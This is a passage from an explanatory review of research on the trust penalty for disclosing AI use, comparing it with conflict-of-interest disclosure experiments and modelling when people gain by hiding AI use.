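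### Human readers of research

Leysen and colleagues knew of no experiment that changes only the AI-use statement shown to human reviewers, and none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) comes closest. It randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers at ICML, another machine-learning conference, to a stricter or looser policy on their own use of AI, but did not vary what authors disclosed.

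The most encouraging result for honest authors comes from *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 69 people with machine-learning expertise, most of whom held or were pursuing a doctorate, read abstracts of papers from before ChatGPT's release. Each abstract was the original, a version edited by a small language model, or one the model had written from the rest of the paper. About half of the participants knew which version they were reading, and the others had to guess.

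Those who knew gave higher average ratings to all three versions on all five qualities measured, including trust and clarity. On a scale from −2 to 2, trust in the edited abstracts averaged 0.83 among those who knew and 0.28 among those who guessed. The averages were 0.78 and 0.38 for the originals, and almost identical, at 0.54 and 0.51, for abstracts written entirely by the model. When participants then chose between the three versions of an abstract, 55% of those who knew picked the edited one, while those who guessed had no significant preference.

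This is good evidence that experts can accept AI editing, and weaker evidence that disclosure helps authors. The guessing group had to estimate the AI's involvement in each abstract, and their comments describe searching for telltale signs. An ordinary reader of a paper without an AI-use statement may never think about AI. The experiment therefore compares readers who know about the AI's involvement with readers who suspect it, whereas an author chooses between disclosing AI use and saying nothing. The significance tests also compared each average with the neutral midpoint of the scale, not the informed group with the guessing group. With 33 people guessing, some of the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

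Evidence from real reviews is less favourable to AI-assisted papers, though it concerns suspected AI use, not disclosure. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 and 2025. They estimated from word frequencies how much of each text a model had written, and counted a paper as AI-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%. To compare papers of similar quality, they used the rating from one randomly chosen human review of each paper as the measure of quality. Among papers rated 3 or below in that review, the other human reviewers rated the AI-assisted ones about one point lower than the rest. Among papers rated 8 or above, the study found no difference.

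Reviewers may forgive AI-sounding prose when the research is good and treat it as a sign of carelessness when the research is poor. But there could be a gap even if no reviewer noticed the AI text, because one reviewer's rating is a rough measure of quality. AI-assisted papers were weaker on average, so those rated 3 may have been worse than other papers rated 3. The finding for strong papers is also uncertain, because only 29 of the 1,316 papers in that group counted as AI-assisted.

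### Labels and longer statements in the news

Newspaper readers seem to object most when they think nobody supervised the AI. In experiments from 2024, Altay and Gilardi found that people thought headlines labelled "AI-generated" were less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) report in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* that Altay and Gilardi attributed this to readers thinking the label meant that AI had produced everything without human oversight.

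Milder wording had a much smaller effect in *Penalizing Transparency?* (Cheong, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 1,970 people the same human-written article about health, in some cases with a line above it saying that it "was created with assistance from" AI tools. The line lowered ratings of the article's trustworthiness, quality and similar features by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. About a fifth of participants could not correctly recall whether they had seen the line, so the effect on attentive readers may be somewhat larger.

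A detailed disclosure did worse than a short one in a study of 40 people by Prajod and colleagues, although more detail should help if readers assume the worst about a short label. Everyone first read four articles with no disclosure. One group then read eight with a single line about AI, such as a note that an AI tool had added "an extra layer to the editing process". The other group read eight with a paragraph containing a description of the AI's tasks, a statement that human editors had reviewed the article, and an address for reporting errors. Prajod and colleagues excluded six people who had failed to notice or read the disclosure in at least one session, despite instructions to read it.

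For the remaining 34, trust in the articles averaged 10.3 out of 15 with no disclosure, 10.4 with a one-line disclosure and 9.9 with a paragraph-long one. The fall came entirely from lifestyle articles, while trust in political ones hardly changed. Half of readers would have subscribed to the fictional news outlet after articles without disclosure, compared with 22% (four people out of 18) after articles with a paragraph reporting heavy AI use.

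A study of 34 people is too small to settle the matter, and its design allows other explanations. The articles without disclosure always came first, so tiredness or boredom may have lowered later ratings. The paragraph disclosures also reported more AI use than the one-line disclosures. For lightly edited articles, the line mentioned only a final layer of editing, while the paragraph listed help with structure, language and fact-checking. Readers may have reacted to the longer list of tasks rather than to the detail itself. Although participants trusted articles with the paragraph less, 22 of the 34 said they preferred it, and most of those who preferred one line wanted the option of clicking for more.

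A label can affect trust in a source without changing what people believe. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports lower perceived accuracy but few wider effects. According to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn’t stop people*, labels did not make policy messages less persuasive. However, *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels made true scientific posts seem less credible and false ones more credible.

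### Who discloses

A disclosure rule would be harder to defend if it penalized some groups more than others. Cheong and colleagues tested for this by varying the photo, name and biography above their article, so that the author appeared to be Asian, Black or White, and a man, a woman or non-binary. The human raters' penalty did not differ significantly between groups. But the penalty was tiny overall, and the experiment had 18 versions with roughly 110 readers each, so it could have missed a difference between groups as large as the penalty itself.

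AI raters did treat the groups differently. Cheong and colleagues collected 2,520 ratings of the article from two models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B. Without a disclosure, GPT-4o-mini rated Black authors 0.137 points higher than Asian authors, and Qwen rated women 0.133 points higher than men. These advantages largely disappeared when the article disclosed AI help, so the authors who had them lost the most by disclosing it. Both models are old and small, and newer ones may behave differently.

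Among software engineers, the difference between women and men was larger. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), Acar, Gai and colleagues had engineers review identical code by a colleague who had supposedly worked with or without AI. According to Dataconomy's *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (2025), the 1,026 participants rated the colleague's competence 9% lower on average when they thought the colleague had used AI (6.18 instead of 6.80 on an 11-point scale). LeadDev reports that the drop was 6% for men and 13% for women, and that male engineers who did not use AI themselves rated women who did 26% lower.

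The 26% comes from a small part of the sample and is the least certain of these figures. Still, the contrast with the news experiment makes sense, because Cheong and colleagues asked about an article, whereas the engineers judged a person's competence in a field where people already question women's ability. If a woman's code looks good, a sceptical colleague can credit the AI. Acar and colleagues also report a heavier penalty for older workers, although their experiment mainly compared women and men.

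A strong reputation did not protect a composer from the penalty in a test described by Carnevale (2026) in *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI*. Participants heard the same short piece of music and were told that its composer was either Hans Zimmer, who has won Academy Awards for film scores, or a first-year music student. Some were also told that the composer had worked "in collaboration with AI technology". That information damaged both reputations, although listeners assumed that Zimmer had relied on the AI less than the student had.

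In a second experiment, participants read about an advertising employee known for creativity. The employee either said nothing about AI or said that they used it for creative work, used it only for administration, or avoided it on principle. Disclosing AI use harmed the employee's reputation, but saying they avoided AI did not improve it compared with saying nothing. Declaring that no AI was used may therefore bring an honest author no benefit, at least where readers assume human work by default. In the experiment with family doctors, the comparison group said they never used AI. If saying so brings no benefit in medicine either, most of the gap in that experiment was a penalty for using AI.

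### Who is judging

People who use AI themselves may be more forgiving of others who use it. Among the engineers, the harshest ratings came from men who did not use AI, and the result of Reif's hiring experiment also depended on the managers' own use. The loss of trust seems more persistent. When Schilke and Reimann pooled their experiments, they found a smaller penalty among evaluators who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear, and frequent use of AI made no difference.

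The experts in Akpinar and colleagues' experiment may have been so relaxed partly because all 69 had used language models. They still disagreed about disclosure, and Akpinar and colleagues used a questionnaire to sort them into three groups. The largest, 39%, liked AI and strongly favoured disclosing its use. Another 35% liked it even more but did not think authors should always have to disclose it, and 26% were sceptical of what it could do. An author who discloses AI use to a conference cannot know which kind of reader will be assigned to the paper.

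### What other people disclose

A disclosure stands out more when few other people make one. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with human-written Airbnb profiles. Telling people that AI had written a profile reduced their trust in it when they believed they were seeing a mix of AI-written and human-written profiles, but not when they thought AI had written all of them. Related research on warnings attached to disputed content found that when only some items carry a warning, the others gain credibility.

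Kim and colleagues' coffee-maker posts fit this pattern. Managers who saw one post at a time applied a 30% discount to AI users. Managers who divided a bonus between four writers gave the two AI users 35 cents of the dollar, when a 30% discount would have given them 41. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, aversion to AI was also about twice as large when the same person judged both AI and a human as when different people judged each.

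This also matters for the simulated conference, where one author discloses and every other paper reports no AI use. Leysen and colleagues point out that if every paper disclosed and lost the same number of points, the ranking would stay the same. Authors who disclose early, while most others keep quiet, probably face the largest penalty. A disclosure rule would reduce this penalty if everyone followed it, but scrupulous authors would still be at a disadvantage if others ignored it.

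### Whether the penalty is fading

The best evidence that the penalty is fading comes from the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues. The average effect was −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in studies from 2020 on. In the later studies, the effect on judgements of performance or competence was about zero (0.02), but the effects on feelings (−0.17) and behaviour (−0.19) were still negative.

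These figures are weaker evidence about disclosure than they seem, because the newest studies in the analysis date from 2023 and they concern consumers' responses to AI, not to people who use it. Different researchers also ran different experiments in each period, so the change may partly reflect what they chose to study. Zehnle and colleagues add that effects shrink in more realistic research, but in their tables, studies with real incentives, actual behaviour or field settings did not differ significantly from the others when each feature is considered separately.

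The distinction between competence and feelings may be the most useful one, because it suggests how the penalty will change as AI improves. A penalty based on the belief that AI output is poor should shrink. The belief that the author didn't earn the result, or that the work isn't authentic, doesn't depend on the AI being bad. Better AI could even strengthen that belief by leaving the author less to do. The engineers in 2025 still rated AI users as less competent, but they were judging the colleague rather than the AI.

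Studies of disclosure itself show no clear decline in the penalty. In PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing*, Raj says readers' negative reaction lasted throughout the creative-writing experiments. University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* leaves open whether that reaction will persist, shrink or reverse as AI writing becomes more common. Luca Cian, whose experiments from 2022 found that an "AI-generated" label cut trust in news stories by 7 to 14 percentage points, argues in an article for UVA Darden that the penalty has not weakened since. Cian's main evidence is that Schilke and Reimann later found a penalty too. Their finding shows that a penalty still existed, but it can't show a trend because the two teams measured different things. A convincing answer would require repeating the same experiment on similar people several years later.

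The table sets out how each condition changes the penalty and how far the evidence can be relied on.

| Condition | Effect on the penalty | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI helped with writing, code or research advice; AI reviewer | None found | Good for the models tested, but one conference and one wording per level |
| AI agent planned and ran the experiments; AI reviewer | Significant for three of six models | As above |
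| AI did everything; AI reviewer | Significant for all six, from slight to severe | As above |
| AI had a larger role; human readers | Usually larger | Moderate; creative writing is an exception |
| AI-use statement alone; human reviewers of papers | Unknown | No study |
| Experts told that AI edited an abstract | None; ratings were higher | Weak: 69 readers, compared with people who were guessing |
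| Detected AI text in a weak paper rather than a strong one | Larger, by about one point | Moderate for the pattern, weak for the cause; not a test of disclosure |
| Detailed rather than one-line disclosure in news | Larger for lifestyle articles | Weak: 34 readers, and the order was fixed |
| Woman rather than man disclosing | Larger for engineers; no difference found for a news article | One large experiment on each |
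| Author already has a strong reputation | Little or no protection | Limited: one experiment with a direct comparison |
| Evaluator likes technology or thinks AI accurate | Smaller, but still present | Moderate: pooled from one team's experiments |
| Few others disclose | Probably larger | Moderate, mostly from related settings |
| Later years | Smaller for aversion to AI in general; unclear for people who disclose using it | Weak: no long-term repeat of the same experiment |

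## What experiments on conflict-of-interest disclosure found

Nearly two decades before journals began asking about AI, researchers were testing what happens when people have to disclose another fact that may count against them, a conflict of interest. A conflict of interest is a financial or personal stake that could bias a person's advice or research, such as a bonus a financial adviser earns for selling one fund but not another, or money a doctor takes from the company whose drug she prescribes. Regulators usually require advisers to disclose their conflicts, on the theory that clients will discount the advice by the right amount. In experiments, clients often discounted too little, some advisers gave worse advice after disclosing, and honest advisers lost trust along with dishonest ones.

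### The coin-jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure could make advice more biased. In the experiment, which Cain's doctoral dissertation describes in detail, 147 students played six rounds, each with a different jar of coins.

1. An adviser examined the jar closely, knowing that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for another student, the estimator.
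2. The estimator read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed its value. The closer the guess, the more the estimator could earn, up to $5.
3. One group of advisers also earned more for accurate guesses, and their estimators knew this. All the other advisers had a conflict of interest, because they earned more the further the guess rose above the true value, up to $5.50.
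4. For some of the advisers with a conflict, a note in large bold type under the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser earned money. For the rest, the estimator learned nothing about it.

The six jars held $18.16 on average.

| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average guess | Average error of the guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| High guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
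| High guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4. Advisers had also recorded what they privately thought each jar was worth, with a reward for being right. Their suggestions exceeded these private estimates by $3.32 when the conflict was hidden and by $7.10 when it was disclosed.

Estimators did not discount enough to make up for this. Disclosure widened the gap between suggestion and guess by only about $2.50, which was not statistically significant. The average guess of $18.14 was almost exactly right only because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Estimators earned $1.25 a round with disclosure and $1.59 without it, while advisers earned $1.86 with disclosure and $1.50 without it. Both differences fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

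Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more after disclosure. One is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser who expects the listener to discount the number starts with a higher one. The other is moral licensing, in which the guilt most people feel about misleading others weakens because the listener has been warned, so the adviser may feel that a biased number is fair. Both would produce higher suggestions, so the coin-jar experiment can't distinguish between them. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) describes later studies in which the same team examined each mechanism.

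Listeners find it hard to discount a number they have just heard because it pulls their own estimate towards it, an effect called anchoring. In another test in Cain's dissertation, 112 students saw figures that were 50% too high or too low before answering questions such as how many people live in the United States. Some also read a warning that the figures came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The warnings had no significant effect on their answers.

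One weakness of the coin-jar task is that students tended to undervalue the coins, so an adviser who exaggerated could end up closer to the truth than an honest one. Cain's next experiment, with 261 people, used local house prices instead, gave the estimators more information and kept each pair together for several rounds. Estimators now discounted advice significantly when the conflict of interest was disclosed, but disclosure still affected the two sides' earnings much as it had in the coin-jar experiment.

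Other experiments have had more mixed results. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure made advisers think about the norms of their setting. This reduced bias when they believed those norms put clients first, and increased it when they believed the norms put advisers first. Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, let clients rate their advisers in a version of the coin-jar task, and found that concern for reputation curbed self-serving advice only when there was no disclosure.

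Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust* that the experiments with encouraging results often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. A doctor with ties to a drug company may sincerely believe in the drug, and a patient will find that kind of bias much harder to notice or correct.

### Pressure to follow advice one distrusts

People who distrust advice may still follow it if refusing feels rude. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, tested this with real prizes and face-to-face advice. In their first experiment, 240 people in Pittsburgh worked in pairs, one as adviser and the other as chooser. The chooser could roll a die for one of two sets of prizes, and 98% of people in a pilot test had preferred the same set. Some advisers could win a prize of their own only if the chooser took the worse set.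 About half of these advisers had to disclose this in writing and then watched the chooser decide.

The share of choosers who took the worse prizes was 42% without disclosure and 76% with it, although they could see all the prizes. Among choosers whose adviser recommended the worse set, those who learned of the conflict trusted the advice less but felt more uncomfortable about rejecting it. They also liked the adviser slightly less and were less pleased with their choice, so generosity toward the adviser probably does not explain why more of them took the worse prizes. Sah and colleagues compare the disclosure to a panhandler's request, which is hard to refuse in person.

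They repeated the experiment with other prizes and conditions. The table shows how many choosers took the worse prizes.

| Change | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser discloses the conflict | 42% | 76% |
| Adviser discloses it, with larger prizes | 30% | 75% |
| Adviser discloses it, and only the adviser knows one of the prizes | 55% | 82% |
| A note from the experimenters discloses it instead of the adviser | 75% | 53% |
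| Chooser can reconsider after the adviser has left | 71% | 41% |

A further experiment varied who disclosed the conflict and whether the adviser knew about the disclosure. When the adviser disclosed it, 77% of choosers took the worse prizes. That fell to 60% when a note disclosed it with the adviser's knowledge, and to 43% when the note added that the adviser didn't know about the disclosure. Choosers trusted the advice about equally in all three cases, so the differences came from how awkward it was to refuse.

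Privacy reduced the problem but did not remove it. When choosers decided after the adviser had left, 42% of those who had received a disclosure took the worse prizes, compared with 12% of those who had not. In later experiments, mostly about medical advice, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (*Insinuation Anxiety*, 2018) found that disclosure also put pressure on people by making them worry that rejecting the advice would look like an accusation.

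*The Burden of Disclosure* also offers some evidence of moral licensing. Advisers who had won a prize could privately choose which set to roll for. Of those who had disclosed their conflict, 62% chose the better set, compared with 33% of those who had kept quiet about it. Those who kept quiet may have been trying to convince themselves that their recommendation had been honest. The second experiment showed a similar pattern, but the difference was not significant.

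### Avoiding the conflict

In all these experiments, the advisers could not avoid their conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested advisers who could avoid it, and disclosure improved their advice.

They first confirmed the usual result with 97 pairs of people. The adviser knew how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled in, while the other person saw only nine of the dots and had to estimate that number. Advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. Their advice overshot by 29 dots on average when they did not disclose this incentive and by 92 when they had to disclose it.

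In the second experiment, advisers could choose to receive $5 if the estimate was accurate, or accept a conflict of interest that paid $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. When nobody would learn of their choice, 63% accepted the conflict, compared with 33% when they had to disclose it. The average overshoot fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of estimates within ten dots of the truth rose from 14% to 35%.

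Disclosure did not significantly increase bias among advisers who accepted the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people find it harder to excuse themselves for a conflict they have chosen. Most of the advisers who turned the conflict down gave an ethical reason. That answer makes them look good, but they also earned less, averaging $1.79 compared with $3.33 for those who accepted.

A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, added a group who could choose whether to disclose. When there was no disclosure, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict, compared with 16% when disclosure was mandatory and 24% when it was voluntary. In the voluntary group, all 65 advisers who refused the conflict disclosed that they had none, and 11 of the 20 who accepted it disclosed that they had one. The voluntary rule probably worked so well because the experimenters told the person being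 advised whenever an adviser declined to disclose, whereas outside the laboratory an adviser's silence is easier to miss.

These experiments change the case for disclosure. Even if clients don't discount conflicted advice correctly, disclosure can protect them by giving advisers a reason to avoid conflicts of interest. Sah's (2023) review of this research, *The paradox of disclosure*, also concludes that disclosure's effect on advisers matters, as well as how clients interpret it.

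### When the advice is good

In most of this research, advisers had an incentive to give bad advice, so clients were usually right to trust them less after a disclosure. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, Sah and Feiler (2020) ran six experiments with 1,766 people to study how disclosure affects advisers whose advice is sound.

In the first experiment, 374 people chose between two investments, with prizes that depended on the roll of a die. One was worth $17 on average and the other $13. The adviser always recommended the better one. The adviser told some clients that they were "required to tell you" about a $10 bonus the adviser would receive if the client followed the recommendation. The adviser and the client therefore had the same interest.

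Disclosing the bonus raised the share of clients who wanted a different adviser from 14% to 33%, and lowered the share who chose the better investment from 93% to 85%. The first effect did not depend on whether clients could see every prize or had to rely on the adviser for one of them. Among those who could see every prize, 13% chose the worse investment after a disclosure, compared with 4% without one. Sah and Feiler suggest that some clients harmed themselves to punish the adviser. They call the loss of trust a "disclosure penalty", the same term used for AI disclosure.

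In the second experiment, clients could take a fixed sum or accept whatever share of $10 the adviser had decided to give them. With a disclosure, they were willing to depend on the adviser only when the fixed sum fell to $3.13 on average, compared with $3.69 without one. In the third, wording the disclosure as voluntary ("I would like you to know that") did not help. Half of clients wanted a new adviser after a voluntary disclosure, compared with 27% when there was no disclosure.

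Sah and Feiler explain the penalty as a judgement of character, in which clients wonder what kind of person would have such an arrangement and tend to blame the adviser rather than the circumstances. Sah and Feiler tested this by telling some clients that the experimenters had assigned the bonus and that the adviser had no say in it. These advisers were recommending the better investment even though their bonus depended on the worse one. After a plain disclosure, 18% of clients wanted a new adviser, compared with 7% when the disclosure included the explanation and 14% when there was no disclosure. The difference between 7% and 14% was not statistically significant.

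This is good evidence that an outside cause softens the judgement, but the advisers were visibly giving up money. That sacrifice increases trust by itself, and in an earlier experiment it seemed to cancel out the penalty. Sah and Feiler did not test whether the explanation also helps advisers who stand to gain from the client's choice, as most real advisers do.

### Industry funding and scientific readers

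Two studies of medical research had opposite results. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published the first in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) in 2012. According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), 269 specialists in internal medicine read abstracts of invented trials of three invented drugs. The researchers randomly varied what each abstract disclosed about funding and how rigorous the trial was, using features such as its size, blinding and dropout rate.

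The physicians were less willing to believe or act on a trial if industry had funded it. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that they marked down high-quality and low-quality studies by similar amounts. This troubled him and his colleagues, who thought a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its rigour, not its funding (quoted in Petrie-Flom Center, 2012). But the physicians could reasonably reply that good design removes only some of the reasons to doubt an industry-funded trial, because an abstract does not reveal whether the company ran other trials that it never published, or how it chose which outcomes to report.

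The second study, *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019), was a randomised trial using real papers under review at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* from 2014 to 2018. It included 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts. Some reviewers received the authors' full conflict-of-interest declarations and the others did not, but all rated the papers as usual.

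Conflict-of-interest declarations made no significant difference to reviewers' ratings. The Chinese science news site 科学网 (2019) reports that overall quality averaged 2.74 out of 5 among reviewers who saw the declarations and 2.70 among those who did not. Papers whose authors had conflicts averaged 2.96 when reviewers saw the declarations and 2.85 when they did not. The seven other quality ratings did not differ significantly either. Reviewers said that conflicts mattered and that knowing about them would affect their judgement. But when they were asked to rate the paper again as if they had been in the other group, their average moved only from 2.69 to 2.67.

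Several differences between the two studies could explain the contrast. Kesselheim's physicians knew that the trials were invented and that the study concerned funding, so they had reason to pay attention to funding. They had only an abstract and were deciding whether to rely on its result, whereas the journal's reviewers had the whole manuscript and were rating its quality. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don’t Affect Peer Review* (2019) offers another likely reason, that reviewers had no clear guidance on what to do with a conflict. The trial with real reviewers is much stronger evidence for predicting what happens at a journal.

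### Checking declarations against payment records

A declaration of interests is easier to trust if someone else has a record of the payments. In the United States, makers of drugs and medical devices must report their payments to doctors and teaching hospitals to the federal government, which publishes them in a searchable database, Open Payments. If an author is a doctor in the US, anyone can compare the payments listed for the years before a paper appeared with what the paper declares. Because the company files the report, the doctor cannot hide a payment by leaving it out of the declaration.

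In 2018, reporters from *The New York Times* and ProPublica used these records to check the disclosures of José Baselga, then chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. They found that he had received millions of dollars from companies and had failed to disclose industry ties in dozens of research articles. He resigned within days of their report.

A case like this shows how much a single author can leave out, but not how common omissions are. A mismatch does not always mean that an author was hiding something, because the company may have made a mistake or the payment may have been unrelated to the paper. The database also misses most researchers outside the United States and many scientists who are not clinicians.

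Publishing payments might deter doctors from accepting them. Sah and Loewenstein call disclosure self-calibrating, because a doctor loses more by admitting to a paid holiday than to a free pen. They also cite a fall in drug marketing spending in the District of Columbia between 2007 and 2010, under a law that made companies disclose it, though they cannot tell whether doctors or companies caused the fall.

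Evidence from US states fits the idea less well. Deck and Tracy cite a 2019 study by Chen and colleagues of state laws that required public posting of payments to doctors. Payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 but rose for those who had accepted more. If that finding is right, publicity discouraged small gifts but not the large ones, which matter most.

### What carries over to AI

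A client who learns of an adviser's conflict of interest knows which way to adjust for bias, though not by how much. In the first prize experiment, 93% of advisers without a conflict recommended the better set, while most of those with a conflict recommended the worse one. Knowing that a writer used AI does not show a reader which way the conclusions might be wrong, because the AI may have introduced a mistake, caught one or only corrected the grammar. Discounting the conclusions is therefore harder to justify for AI use than for a conflict.

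Sah and Feiler's findings apply best to AI disclosure because they do not depend on the advice being bad. Their clients could see that the advice was good and still wanted another adviser, much as managers paid less for a social media post when they thought its writer had used AI. In both cases, people seem to be judging the person. The results on wording also match, since AI users were penalized even when they volunteered the information.

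Their experiment with an outside cause suggests that people might be more lenient if they knew that an employer had required the use of AI, or that nearly everyone in the field used it. But the adviser in that experiment had no choice, whereas most authors choose to use AI, and nobody seems to have tested an equivalent explanation for authors' use of AI.

An author who expects to be penalized for disclosing AI use may stop using AI, just as advisers turned down the bonus. Turning down the bonus led to better advice, but giving up AI improves a paper only if the AI would have made it worse. An author who writes in a second language could lose useful editing help with no benefit to the paper.

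The advisers in *Nothing to Declare* could accept the conflict or refuse it, and some could stay silent, but none could accept it and then claim to have none, whereas an author can use AI and still declare that they used none. The fear of disclosure that made advisers honest could therefore make some authors dishonest, and the experiment cannot show how many.

Moral licensing is plausible for AI disclosure, but untested. Authors who have disclosed that a model wrote their code might feel less obliged to check it because they have warned readers. But many AI-use statements require authors to accept full responsibility, which might remind them to check, consistent with Sah's finding about professional norms. Strategic exaggeration has a closer parallel in authors who understate the AI's role because they expect a penalty.

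The pressure to follow distrusted advice mostly does not carry over to AI disclosure. Choosers felt it because the adviser stood to gain from their decision and was usually there to see it. A reviewer who never meets the author has little reason to feel awkward about giving a low rating. The remedies do not carry over either. When a third party made the disclosure, choosers felt less pressure, but their trust was not restored. A journal that passes on an author's AI-use statement should not expect this alone to reduce the penalty.

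The trial by John and colleagues gives honest authors some hope. If human reviewers ignore a declaration that they consider important, they may also ignore a routine statement that AI corrected the English. The trial is weaker evidence about how reviewers would treat a statement that an AI agent ran the experiments. Unlike a conflict-of-interest form, which describes the authors' finances, that statement describes how they did the research, which reviewers are supposed to assess.

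The largest difference is in the records. Drug companies must report whom they pay, so anyone who searches a public database can catch an author who hides a payment. There is usually no such check on AI use, because AI companies publish no list of which authors used their models for which papers. They may hold logs of the conversations, but a journal cannot search them, and a model running on the author's own computer may leave no outside record. The experience with conflicts of interest therefore offers little assurance that authors will tell the truth about using AI.

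## When hiding AI use pays better than admitting it

People who use AI can usually deny it, so whether they are better off being honest depends on how the guaranteed loss from disclosing it compares with the possible loss from hiding it.

### The basic condition

A person who discloses AI use suffers the disclosure penalty, D. A person who hides it loses nothing unless someone finds out. If someone does, the person suffers the exposure penalty, E, and any sanction, S, that the rule imposes, such as rejection of the paper. If the detection rate is β, a purely self-interested person hides AI use when

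D > β(E + S)

In Kim and colleagues' first scenario, AI use cut the average offer to a graphic designer from $47 to $33, so D was $14. Suppose exposure would cost the designer the whole $47 and there is no sanction. Hiding AI use then pays whenever the chance of detection is below 30% (14/47). An additional $47 fine would halve that threshold to 15%.

Most people also dislike lying, even when they are sure to get away with it. If L is the private cost of lying, measured in the same units, the condition becomes

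D > β(E + S) + L

If there is no fine, a designer who minds lying as much as losing $10 would hide AI use only if the chance of detection were below about 9%. A designer who minds lying more than losing $14 would disclose even with no chance of detection. When detection is very unlikely, how much people mind lying (L) is almost the only thing that keeps them honest.

The wording of a rule can change L. A researcher can hide AI use by saying nothing when disclosure is voluntary, but has to write something false when a statement is compulsory, as at ICLR, and most people probably find that harder.

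The condition assumes that people care only about the average outcome. An author whose career could end over one exposed lie may disclose AI use even when hiding it leads to a better outcome on average.

### Creators on a platform

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, apply the same comparison to a platform such as YouTube. Each creator makes one piece of content and can use no AI, use AI and disclose it, or use AI and hide it. Five quantities determine the choice.

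- v is the quality of AI-made work, on a scale where human-made work has a quality of 1.
- f is the share of that value that remains once viewers see an AI label. It varies evenly from 0 to 1 across creators, because some audiences mind AI more than others.
- k is the share of the remaining value that survives if the platform catches the creator hiding AI use. If k is 0.8, getting caught costs a further 20%.
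- β is the detection rate.
- p is the penalty the platform imposes on hidden AI use that it detects.

A creator who discloses earns fv, before the platform's commission and the cost of making the piece. A creator who hides AI use earns v if the platform doesn't notice and fkv − p if it does, which averages β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v. Commission and costs are the same either way, so they drop out of the comparison. With no penalty, hiding pays better than disclosing when

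f < (1 − β) / (1 − kβ)

This is the basic condition in different symbols. D is (1 − f)v, E is (1 − fk)v and S is p. L is missing because the creators in Wu and colleagues' model don't mind lying.

With a detection rate of 0.6 and k at 0.8, the cutoff is 0.4 divided by 0.52, or 0.77. If an AI-made piece would earn $100 unlabeled and undetected, and the audience discounts it by 30% for AI use, the creator earns $70 by disclosing and $74 on average by hiding. If the discount is only 20%, disclosing earns slightly more than hiding, $80 compared with an average of $78.

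If the detection rate is 0.1, the cutoff in the same inequality rises to 0.98. Anyone who would lose more than about 2% by disclosing then does better by hiding their AI use. That would include the workers whose bonuses fell by 30% in Kim and colleagues' experiment and the writers whose stories were rated about 6% lower.

Wu and colleagues assume a detection rate above one half, so a rate of 0.1 is outside their range. Their detector is equally accurate on AI-made and human-made work, so a rate below one half would make it worse than tossing a coin. But a detector tuned to avoid false accusations may miss most AI use, and the choice between hiding and disclosing depends only on the chance of catching AI use.

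A penalty lowers the cutoff to

f < [(1 − β)v − βp] / [(1 − kβ)v]

The penalty p is always multiplied by β, so it has little effect when detection is unlikely. The next table gives an example using Wu and colleagues' illustrative values (k = 0.8, a 30% commission, and a production cost of 0.5 for human work), under the added assumption that AI-made work is as good as human work and costs half as much to make.

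| | Detection rate 0.6 | Detection rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Creators who use no AI, without a penalty | 51% | 0% |
| Creators who hide AI use, without a penalty | 26% | 98% |
| Creators who disclose AI use, without a penalty | 23% | 2% |
| Smallest penalty that ends hiding, relative to the earnings of an unlabelled piece | 11% | 309% |

Once the penalty is large enough that no one hides AI use, 64% of creators use no AI and 36% use it and disclose it, whatever the detection rate. With a detection rate of 0.6, about half of those who had been hiding AI use start to disclose it, and the other half stop using AI.

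### Who gains from a disclosure rule

Wu and colleagues compare mandatory disclosure with a policy in which the platform labels whatever AI use it detects and punishes nobody. Mandatory disclosure earns the platform more only when AI-made work is moderately good and moderately cheap. If AI-made work is poor, the rule mostly discourages people from using AI, and engagement doesn't rise enough to make up for it. If AI-made work is excellent, the rule attaches an off-putting label to content that viewers would otherwise have enjoyed. As AI improves, the most profitable penalty for hiding its use falls from a level high enough to stop all hiding to a moderate one, and eventually to zero.

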